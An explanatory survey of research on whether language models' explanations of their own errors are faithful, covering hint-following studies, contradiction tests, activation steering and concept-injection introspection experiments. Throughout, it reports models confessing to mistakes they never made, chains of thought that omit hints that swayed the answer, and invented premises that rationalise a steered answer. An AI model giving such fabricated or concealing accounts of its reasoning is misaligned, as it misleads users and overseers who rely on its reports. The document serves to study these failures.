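In a post on AI Weirdness, ChatGPT apologized for advising the user to hire a giraffe as chief executive, which it had never done. It explained that it had given too much weight to "superficial traits" and not enough to "executive competency". Playing along may be a sensible response to a joke, but the same post has a more worrying case. ChatGPT also apologized for telling the user to plant radishes too late, though it had never given that advice either, and explained that its advice had been generic and better suited to frost-sensitive crops such as tomatoes. Someone who had actually received that advice would probably have believed the explanation.

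Rates of false confession vary widely between models. In *Did you lie?* (2026), 17.5–20% of Llama-3.3-70B's answers about each of four traits were confessions, though nobody had trained it to have those traits. The rate for two Qwen models was 0–2.5%. One trait was making up citations, which an ordinary model may sometimes do, so some of these confessions could be true.

*OP-Bench* (2026) includes "Do you remember..." questions about invented past conversations, which test whether a model will go along with a false memory. For a structural error, a closer control is a conversation in which the model answered the same question correctly. The investigator tells the model that its answer is wrong and asks what caused the mistake. If the model gives the same cause as often as it does for the real error, its explanation doesn't depend on whether it made an error.

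### A plan for one miscount

Suppose an open model, running without tools or written reasoning, says that "strawberry" has two r's, and tests with different token splits have shown that tokenization causes most of these errors. The investigator saves the conversation and collects 100 replies under each of six conditions:

| Condition | Question |
|---|---|
| Original conversation, no reveal | How did you arrive at that answer? |
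| Original conversation, told it is wrong | That answer is wrong. What caused the mistake? |
| Original conversation, given the right answer | The correct answer is three. What caused the mistake? |
| Fresh conversation with a quoted transcript | A language model gave this answer. The correct answer is three. What caused the mistake? |
| A run that correctly answered "three" | That answer is wrong. What caused the mistake? |
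| Original conversation, false cause suggested | The correct answer is three. Was the mistake caused by your input being cut off? |

Each set of 100 should use four wordings, 25 times each, with the temperature above zero. With 100 replies per condition, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points between two conditions could easily be due to chance. If the model almost never counts the r's correctly, the fifth condition can use a similar word that it does count correctly.

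The investigator can use another 100 replies to ask for a prediction: "What number would you have given if the word had been spelled out letter by letter?" The reply is easy to check because the investigator has already run that test. The question hints at tokenization, so it needs its own copy and a comparison question about a change that made no difference. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) used similar predictions with models that take both images and text. Each model received only one of the two inputs and predicted what it would answer if given both. Removing one cue from the prompt raised the median rate of predicted changes on one dataset from 10.3% to 32.0%, so the prediction question also needs several wordings.

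For every reply, the investigator records:

- the model version, the settings and the exact text sent, including any system prompt
- whether reasoning from the earlier turn was still in the context
- the full reply, with the first cause it names and any others
- whether the model disputes the error, and any new count it gives

Suppose the model blames tokenization in 10 of 100 replies before the reveal, 80 after it and 78 in the fresh conversation. Then it seems to give this explanation mainly because it has learned of the error, and a transcript is enough to prompt the explanation. If it also blames tokenization in 75 of 100 replies about the correct answer, it would have given this explanation whether or not it had miscounted. The explanation of the real error is still true, but the model's giving it is hardly evidence that it is. If the model agrees in 40 of 100 replies that its input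 was cut off, its agreement with any cause a user suggests is very weak evidence for that cause.

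## Scoring an explanation against the measured cause

The investigator now has a set of errors, a measured cause for each one, and the model's explanations. Scoring the explanations by how often they match the measured causes can make worthless explanations look fairly good.

### Omissions and false attributions

An explanation can leave out the real cause, or it can name something that had no effect. Zhou and colleagues, who put suggested answers into questions, score these two mistakes separately:

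omission rate = P(explanation doesn't name the cause | it produced the answer)

false-attribution rate = P(explanation names the cause | it did not produce the answer)

balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false-attribution rate) / 2

A model that always names the cause, never names it or names it at random has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

These formulas need a yes-or-no label for every answer, but an intervention usually gives a difference between two error rates. Zhou and colleagues get their labels by rerunning each question four times without the suggestion. If the model's answer followed the suggestion and at most one rerun gave that answer, they count the suggestion as influential. If three or four reruns gave that answer, or the model hadn't followed the suggestion, they count it as non-influential. They drop cases where exactly two reruns gave the suggested answer. For tokenization,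 an investigator could rerun each miscount four times with the letters exposed and count how often the wrong number comes back, keeping the unusual token split as a control.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) applies the same logic by adding text to the input. One example inserts "secretly" into a sentence about Jordan staying late to finish a colleague's report. A faithful explanation mentions the word if and only if it changed the model's judgment of Jordan.

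Here is an invented example. A model makes 200 letter-counting errors, and interventions show that tokenization caused 120 of them.

| Measured cause | Model blames tokenization | Model doesn't blame it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| Something else | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Total | 190 | 10 | 200 |

The explanation agrees with the measurement in 114 + 4 = 118 cases, or 59%. The omission rate is low, at 6/120 = 5%, but the false-attribution rate is 76/80 = 95%, so balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as chance. Tokenization caused 60% of all the errors, and also 60% (114/190) of those for which the model gives tokenization as the cause. Reading that explanation therefore doesn't change the probability that tokenization caused a given error.

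Raw agreement depends heavily on the mix of errors. If tokenization had caused 180 of the 200 errors and the model had blamed it at the same rates as before, agreement would rise to 86%, but balanced accuracy would still be 50%. When there are several possible causes, the investigator should score each one separately. A model that lists every cause for every error then omits none of the real causes, but it falsely blames all the others.

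Researchers should report balanced accuracy with both error rates, because opposite error patterns can produce almost the same score. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with user suggestions, GPT-5 mini scored 53%, and it credited the suggestions whether or not they had influenced its answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 53%, but it named only 8% of the influential suggestions and 1% of the others. Gemini scored 96% when the planted answer was an answer key in the system prompt, though that score is based on only 40 influential cases. A model that explains one kind of cause accurately may therefore do poorly on another, and none of these tests involved a cause in the model's architecture.

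### Hints that models follow but don't mention

Most research on unfaithful explanations has focused on omissions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes a 2023 study in which Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. These included suggested answers and patterns in the positions of correct answers. The features swayed the models' answers, and the models' chains of thought argued for those answers without mentioning the features. The design is attractive because the experimenter adds the cause and can remove it.

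In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) applied the test to reasoning models. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept the cases where the model switched to the cued answer, and had another model judge whether the chain of thought described the cue's influence. Repeating the cue wasn't enough to count. DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base model. When the cue was a black square beside an option, R1's rate fell to 25%. When the user doubted the answer by asking "Are you sure?", hardly any model acknowledged the effect.

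These rates may slightly overstate omissions, because some answers probably switched to the cued option for other reasons, and the model was then right not to mention the cue. Chance or sensitivity to wording changed 1–5% of answers, while the cues produced switches in roughly 10–30% of cases.

Yanda Chen and colleagues reported lower rates in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which tested six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young used the same six kinds on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend heavily on how the reasoning is classified. Three automatic methods for classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to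 12.9 percentage points apart, and on some hints they agreed little more than chance would predict. An investigator should have two readers label a sample of explanations without knowing the measured causes.

The score also depends on which text the readers see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) covers 10,506 cases in which models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer shown to the user, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. Such words can appear even when the model hasn't recognized the hint's influence, so the true omission rates could be higher.

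Newer models are less easily swayed by wrong suggestions, but their explanations still omit influences on their answers. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, wrong suggestions changed frontier models' answers on 0.6–5.9% of trivia questions and 3.1–11.8% of questions about common misconceptions. When a suggestion changed an answer, Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged its influence in the final answer 10% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 17%. All eleven frontier models had balanced accuracies between 50% and 66%.

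*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with subtler cues, such as a user's political or ethical leaning. The researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to that leaning. For every model, such statements were 8 to 77 percentage points less frequent when the leaning came from a tool's output than when identical text was in the user's message. They were also less frequent when models had to infer the leaning from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it directly.

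Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to use the hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) replicates this result on eleven models, using hints that give the answer only after a calculation. A model can hardly hide the hint if it has to write out that calculation. Structural errors often require no written reasoning. A model can drop a carry or miscount letters in a single forward pass, and no sentence in the prompt identifies the cause. Its chain of thought will therefore probably omit such causes at least as often as it omits hints. Hint experiments provide little evidence about the opposite mistake, blaming tokenization for errors it didn't cause.

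### Contradictory reasons without a planted hint

Planted hints may exaggerate the problem, since ordinary users rarely put answer keys in their questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead looked for reasons that contradict each other. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", filtered so that giving the same answer to both would be a contradiction. Fifteen models answered each question ten times.

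In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly said no in 198 of 200 runs, and in the published example it based its answer on the hemisphere each place is in. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200 runs. In the published example of that answer, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

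A single contradiction could be chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points across similar questions, and this lean had to favour the wrong answer on the less accurate question of the pair. By these criteria, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning had the lowest rate of these, at 0.04%, or two pairs. Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a larger reasoning budget slightly raised its rate, because it began inventing reasons on questions it had previously declined to answer.

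The low rates for the better models are encouraging, but this test catches only unfaithfulness that produces a contradiction. A model that gives the same false reason every time would pass. A contradiction also doesn't identify the real cause. The researchers suggest that a model leans towards an answer and then rationalizes it, and probes could partly detect the lean before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that the wording of a question might instead change which facts the model recalls, and then the stated facts could have produced the answer.

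### Explanations that predict behaviour

Good evidence also supports self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that hint and contradiction tests depend on weaknesses that disappear as models improve, and proposes measuring whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's details, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains the decision. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar patient who differs in at most two details and predicts the first model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The scores are

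simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without

normalized gain = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for instance, the normalized gain is 10/30, so the explanation has removed a third of the mistakes. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* uses a similar idea to train models.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from real datasets on subjects such as health and income. Explanations from every model raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This is a normalized gain of 11.0–36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Even a perfect explanation couldn't have corrected all of them, because models don't always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, which had a normalized gain of 35.6%,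 the researchers estimate a ceiling of 77.8%.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

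Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked models for an explanation that they could test directly. A model classified a text, for example a film review as positive or negative, then edited it as little as possible to change its own classification, and finally classified the edited text. If f(x) is the model's label for text x, and x′ is its edited version, then

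flip rate = (1/N) × (number of texts for which f(x′) ≠ f(x))

Across ten Llama and Qwen models ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, the flip rate rose with size (ρ = 0.87), by about 12 percentage points for each doubling. Prompting a model to identify its reasons before editing moved the edits closer to the evidence people had marked as important. This made the explanations look better, but the flip rate fell, meaning they were less faithful.

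The trend with size may reflect a better understanding of film reviews rather than better self-knowledge. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would flip the verdict of almost any competent classifier, so a large model could suggest that edit without knowing how it reaches its own verdicts. Having another model write the edits would help to separate the two explanations. Kalyvas and colleagues warn against treating the edits as direct access to a model's internal reasoning.

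Testing whether an explanation predicts behaviour is weaker than testing whether it names the right mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. Someone who believed this would correctly predict 95, and most of Haiku's other answers to easy sums, but the explanation is false. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that many faithfulness tests assume that models making the same predictions must reason in the same way. A true explanation may also be little help in predicting behaviour. "I read tokens, not letters" may correctly identify the cause of a miscount but give no idea which words the model will miscount next.

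Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain in prediction averaged 28.0–33.2% with these substitutes, compared with 30.2–35.9% for the models' own explanations. Most of the gain therefore required no knowledge of the particular model's internal workings.

An investigator can make the test more demanding by choosing altered inputs for which rival explanations predict different results. To test whether a dropped carry caused an error in 77778+22222, the investigator can use one variant that removes the carries and one that keeps them. An explanation that blames the length of the numbers predicts no change in either variant. For a miscount, the model can propose an edit that would correct the answer, but a successful edit doesn't prove the stated reason, as with the commas between the repeated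 apples.

### Steering a model to a wrong answer

If a model has settled on an answer before it starts to reason, its reasoning may be only a justification. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests for this by cutting the chain of thought short. If the answer stays the same no matter how early the cut, the missing reasoning probably had little effect on it. But the paper notes that reasoning written after the fact can still be faithful, and that reasoning that affects the answer can be unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers that stayed the same with or without reasoning were most common where the model had a strong prior belief, while unfaithfulness alone was more likely where its belief was weak.

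Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, inserted an early answer into the activations of language models. They used five Gemma and Qwen models of up to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each, they took the average activations just before the model began reasoning towards "yes" and subtracted the average before "no". On three of the four tasks, the resulting direction w usually predicted the final answer with an AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case) above 0.9. On logic problems, where models generally gained more from working through the steps, the AUC was 0.69–0.88.

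The researchers then chose questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed its activations towards the wrong answer while it wrote:

new activations = old activations + α × w

The number α sets the strength and direction of the push. Steering flipped many answers, more than an equally strong push in a random direction at right angles to w. The random push is a needed control because a strong enough push in any direction can reduce a model to guessing, which flips about half the answers to yes-or-no questions.

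Since the experimenters know what changed the answer, they can compare that cause with the reasons the model writes. In one case, a model that had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi changed its answer after steering and wrote that Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean inventing a false premise that supports the answer. In other cases, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Incoherent reasoning, which has both faults, became more common as the steering grew stronger.

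Steering continued while the model wrote its reasoning, so it could have produced the false premise about Messi, which could then have helped produce the wrong answer. In the same study, replacing the reasoning with dots changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, which suggests that the reasoning often mattered little. But substituting misleading reasoning changed more than half the answers about anachronisms in every model. A cleaner test would be to give the steered reasoning to an unsteered copy of the model. If the copy also answered wrongly, the reasoning would be part of the cause.

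### What would falsify a claim about the mechanism

An explanation that omits a cause could still depend on it. For example, the network might use information about a hint while composing an explanation that never mentions it. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for deciding whether an experiment has shown such dependence.

The study presented 2,116 questions, each with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three small Qwen and Llama models, but their explanations credited the expert in only 0.4–6.4% of cases. Eftekharizadeh then kept the wrong answer fixed, so that a changed answer could not account for changes in the explanation, and looked for signs that the network used the sentence about the expert while explaining.

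Researchers usually offer three kinds of evidence for this. Each has an innocent interpretation, so Eftekharizadeh pairs it with a control that removes the cue's identity and keeps everything else as similar as possible.

| Evidence | Innocent interpretation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation | They matter for any fluent text | Random components of the same type and layer | 1.85 times the control's effect, below the required 2 |
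| Copying activations from the answering run changes the explanation's next-word probabilities | Any foreign activations would do so | Activations from a run with a different cue | 0.194 with the original cue, 0.189 with the other |
| A direction in the activations identifies the cue, and editing along it changes those probabilities | The fitting procedure alone produces the effect | A direction fitted with the cue labels shuffled | The shuffled direction reproduced 61–76% of the largest effect |

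The quantity that counts is the excess over the control:

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control intervention

The direction test requires an effect distinguishable from zero. The control must reproduce less than half of that effect, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, and the control's own effect must be close to zero. Eftekharizadeh fixed these thresholds before looking at the test data. In the strongest result, the direction identified the cue almost perfectly (R² of about 0.95) and had a larger effect than a random direction of typical size and shape. Only the comparison with shuffled labels showed how much of that effect came from the fitting procedure.

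If an explanation fails the standard, its use of the cue is "not established", since the network could still use the cue in a way that these interventions miss. Passing isn't enough to establish that use either. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure, but the real and control edits had changed its activations by different amounts. Changing the cue also changed both which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the answer being explained.

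To show that a model's "I dropped a carry" reflects the actual failed carry, an investigator would have to alter the carry information in the activations, keep the wrong sum in the text, and find that the model stops blaming the carry. As a control, an edit of the same size fitted with shuffled carry labels should leave the explanation largely unchanged.

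## Telling access to internal states from general knowledge

When a model correctly attributes a miscount to tokenization, the explanation may come only from general knowledge, or the model's internal state while it was counting may have influenced it. In the second case, the explanation is evidence about this particular error, and an investigator could learn from it before running any interventions.

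Telling these apart means testing for privileged access, which is always relative to some observer. A network's weights and its input together determine its activations, so someone with both could compute anything the model could report. The useful comparison is with an observer who has the same text but not the internal state. Researchers make it in several ways:

- They give the text to another model and ask it the same question about the first one.
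- They train a simple classifier to predict the right answer from the input alone. If it does as well as the model, the model didn't need access to its own state to succeed.
- They alter the model's activations and leave the text unchanged. Anyone who reads only the text must give the same answer with and without the alteration, so a report that reliably differs can't have come from the text.

With either kind of observer, the quantity to estimate is

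self-advantage = accuracy of the model's reports about itself − accuracy of the best observer

The outside observer that the model is compared with has to be the best available, because a weak one makes any model look as if it has privileged access to its own internal states. Altering the model's activations avoids this problem, but doing so requires access to the network and puts the model in a state that ordinary use might never produce.

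### Predicting oneself and judging grammar

In *Looking Inward* (2024), which *Agentic Large Language Models* summarizes, Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second did. Since the second had the same behavioural data, the first seems to have used information that the data didn't contain.

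Binder and colleagues point out that this could be self-simulation. A model asked whether its answer to some question would be an even number could work out the answer internally and check whether it is even. This counts as privileged access because an observer without the model's weights can't do it, but it reveals only what the model would answer. A model that simulated itself could correctly predict that it would find two r's in "strawberry" without having any access to the cause of the error.

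Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no self-advantage in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). A model's opinion about whether a sentence is grammatical can be compared with the probability it assigns to that sentence. If the opinion comes from looking inward, it should follow the model's own probabilities more closely than another model's:

self-advantage = correlation(A's judgments, A's probabilities) − correlation(A's judgments, B's probabilities)

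The model's grammar judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. This result is limited because some of the models were fairly small, and because models that have learned from similar text agree about most sentences, which makes any advantage in judging oneself hard to detect. Binder and colleagues had also trained their model to predict its own behavior. An ordinary chatbot has had no such training, so the grammar test is closer to the situation of someone questioning one.

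Comșa and Shanahan's less strict definition of introspection, from the same year, requires a self-report to be accurate and to be caused by the state it describes. Gemini's correct guess about its temperature meets this definition. It fails the test in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, which requires a self-report to be more reliable than any process a third party could run with the same amount of computation.

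The stricter definition is the useful one for structural errors. When a model correctly blames tokenization for a miscount, its explanation could pass a loose causal test, because the token split caused the miscount and the miscount prompted the explanation. But the model would have given the same explanation if the miscount had come from a late layer's tendency to produce "two".

### Concept injection

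Concept injection keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model's state. To get a vector for a word's concept, Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words. In the test, the experimenter tells the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. During the test, the experimenter multiplies the vector by a strength α and adds it to the activations at one layer.

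The injection started just before the question and continued throughout the reply. For Claude Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network, with α at 2 or 4. Another model graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, claim a detection before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written "amphitheaters" for no reason can infer from its own text that something is odd. In one such reply, the model denied any injection, wrote "my typical amphitheaters", and then reversed its denial.

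Opus 4.1's success rate of about 20% is informative because the production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without injections. Lindsey also checked whether injections simply made the model say yes, and found that they did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Random vectors worked worse, with nine detections in 100 trials even at four times the usual strength. The result also depends on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, yes answers rose from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

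Lindsey's four criteria for an introspective report are easier to grasp when applied to a model that says it dropped a carry:

- Accuracy: a carry did fail.
- Grounding: if the carry had been correct inside the network, the model would not have said this.
- Internality: the model didn't work it out from the wrong digit in its answer.
- Metacognitive representation: the network registered that its own carry had failed before it put this into words.

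Concept injection tests the first three criteria fairly directly when the question is whether a thought has been injected, but its evidence for the fourth is indirect. A model pushed towards the word "love" may write "I am thinking about love" without having registered anything about its state, so Lindsey asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Answering "yes" seems to require a further step, because the injected concept doesn't itself supply that answer.

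### What happens in the network

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, traces that step in Gemma 3 27B. By default, a set of features in the later layers, which the researchers call gates, pushes the model towards answering "no". Many features in earlier layers respond to injected vectors, each to different directions, and together they suppress the gates so that the model can answer "yes". When the researchers returned 200 gate features to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from an injected run into a normal one and changed nothing else, the model claimed to detect an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

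Naming the concept depends on largely separate components in later layers. With the gates back at normal, the model still named the concept 46.2% of the time when the researchers began a "yes" answer for it, compared with 57.7% before.

Training affects whether a model reports what it detects. The base version of Gemma, which has been pretrained but not trained further into a chatbot, reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo, another model family, false alarms almost vanished after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that underlies refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A model's denial that it noticed anything is therefore weak evidence that there was no injection.

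*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replaced the yes-or-no question with a harder one. The prompt lists ten tokens, the experimenter injects a concept at one of them or at none, and the model has to answer with a position or "none". The researchers score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't infer the position from text it has already written. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, Qwen3-4B found the right one 54% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 44% and Gemma 3 12B 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. These figures come from concepts, layers and injection strengths chosen because they worked well for each model. When the researchers wrote the concept words into the list and injected nothing, the models seldom picked the positions of those words.

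The researchers found one group of attention heads that affects whether the model reports a position, and one or two heads in a later layer that help select which position it reports. They then combined activity from two runs with injections at different positions, taking the first group's outputs from one run and the later heads' outputs from the other. The models named the position from the later heads' run in 38–40% of trials and the position from the first group's run in 3–5%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that removing whole attention layers one at a time hardly affected detection. The results may be compatible, because dozens of heads in several layers could compensate for one another, and locating an injection requires moving information between positions more than detecting it does.

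### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect and name an injected concept by separate means, so a model can notice an injection and then guess what it was. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections in its coherent replies and had no false alarms in 30 control trials. It named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple".

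Whatever concept the experimenter injected, both models' wrong guesses were common, concrete, pleasant things. If the models could partly perceive the concept, their wrong guesses should be related to it, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald attribute the correct guesses to the injection, which keeps pushing the model to talk about the concept while it writes. Their other experiments fit this account. When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected it about as often, but mentioned the concept much less if the injection had been in the middle or late layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Lindsey's injections also continued during the reply, so Claude may have named the injected concepts in the same way.

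The detections also call for some caution, because at many layers Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers and strengths where Qwen reported injections in itself clearly more often than in another model. Even at one of those settings, an injected Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so some of the effect remains, but a single detection rate clearly reflects more than detection.

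Lederman and Mahowald compare their findings with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people may sense that something happened in their minds and then make up what it was. Explanations of errors might work similarly. A model could have a real signal that its count went wrong and then guess the best-known cause, "tokenization", much as models in the experiments guessed "apple". The experiments involved no errors, so this is only an analogy, but it shows how an explanation could depend partly on the model's state and still be unreliable about the cause.

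### Input-only classifiers and altered prompts

The most thorough criticism comes from Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They require an introspective report to depend on privileged access and to come from a second-order computation, in which the network represents something about its own representations. Privileged access isn't enough, they argue, because everything a network does is a computation on its activations, including tasks nobody calls introspection, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would often be right without monitoring anything as its own state.

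Singh and colleagues first re-examined experiments in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had trained a probe to separate short sentences about unethical actions from sentences about other actions, then labelled each sentence by how strongly it activated the model along the probe's direction. They showed the model labelled examples, asked it to label new sentences, and took its success as evidence that models can monitor their activations. But the labels also largely follow the ethics of the sentences, which the model can judge by reading them. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethics labels before training the probe, which gave a direction in the same activations that no longer matched the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

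Ji-An and colleagues had also made labels from the directions along which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these labels from the words' initial embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the network before it has processed any context. The classifier matched or beat the model at this task.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between a model's knowledge and a claim in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the model's activations encoded each answer, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues' classifier received only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", not the claim.

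| Model and answer measured | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, known answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, claimed answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, known answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, claimed answer | 42% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier picks up how common the names are. They conclude only that success on these tasks doesn't require access to the activations, though the models might still have used that access.

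Concept injection meets the requirement of privileged access because it leaves the text unchanged. Their objection is that an injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. They added a condition called "gaslight", which leaves the activations alone but starts the prompt with a long insistence that the model is obsessed with some concept, such as sushi. When the models could answer only "injected" or "not injected", they often labelled these trials as injections. Gemma 3 27B did so 48.5% of the time, compared with 10.9% for actual injections and never when there was neither an injection nor a gaslight prompt.

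Singh and colleagues then offered a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one of the two wordings they tried, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injected" | "Prompt manipulated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Concept injected | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Prompt manipulated | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model usually detected interference after an injection, but attributed it to a manipulated prompt almost as often as to an injection. It answered "injected" after 40.2% of injections and 17.3% of manipulated prompts, mostly because it missed so many of the manipulated prompts. When it reported either kind of interference, it answered "injected" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% after a manipulated prompt, a modest difference given how much the results varied between concepts. With the other wording, it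 performed near chance, and Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

The results of the three-way test are hard to interpret, though. A model could identify the manipulated prompt just by reading it, yet Llama did so only 27.7% of the time. Llama may not have understood the task, in which case its failure is little evidence about its access to its activations. Singh and colleagues also couldn't test the Claude models in which Lindsey found the strongest effects. Lindsey had run a related check on those models, injecting a concept while they read an unrelated sentence. They could repeat the sentence and also name the injected "thought" well above chance, so they didn't simply mistake the injection for text. But Lindsey's prompt told the models which was which, while Singh and colleagues asked theirs to work out the source.

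Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models lack introspection. They think training could probably teach a model to separate the two kinds of interference, but say that even this wouldn't establish that the model performs a second-order computation.

### Replies and later experiments

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) gives the most direct reply, rejecting anomaly detection as an alternative to introspection. By Lindsey's criteria, noticing an internally caused change is introspective access, provided that the report depends on the change, doesn't rely on the model reading its own output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. The paper's ten-position task also requires the model to identify where the change is, so a general sense that something is odd isn't enough to solve it.

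In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested how hard it is to locate an injected vector. They injected vectors into one of nine numbered sentences while OLMo 3 32B read them, and trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the activations at the point where the model answers. Early in OLMo's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. At the end of pretraining, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The probe also scored 37.2% on a network with random weights. The architecture therefore carries forward a trace of the injection even without training, and a model that reports the location may only be using information that is easy to extract from its activations. The trained model's 89.6% accuracy was also for vectors injected at layer 0, and it fell to 37.7% when they were injected at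 layer 6.

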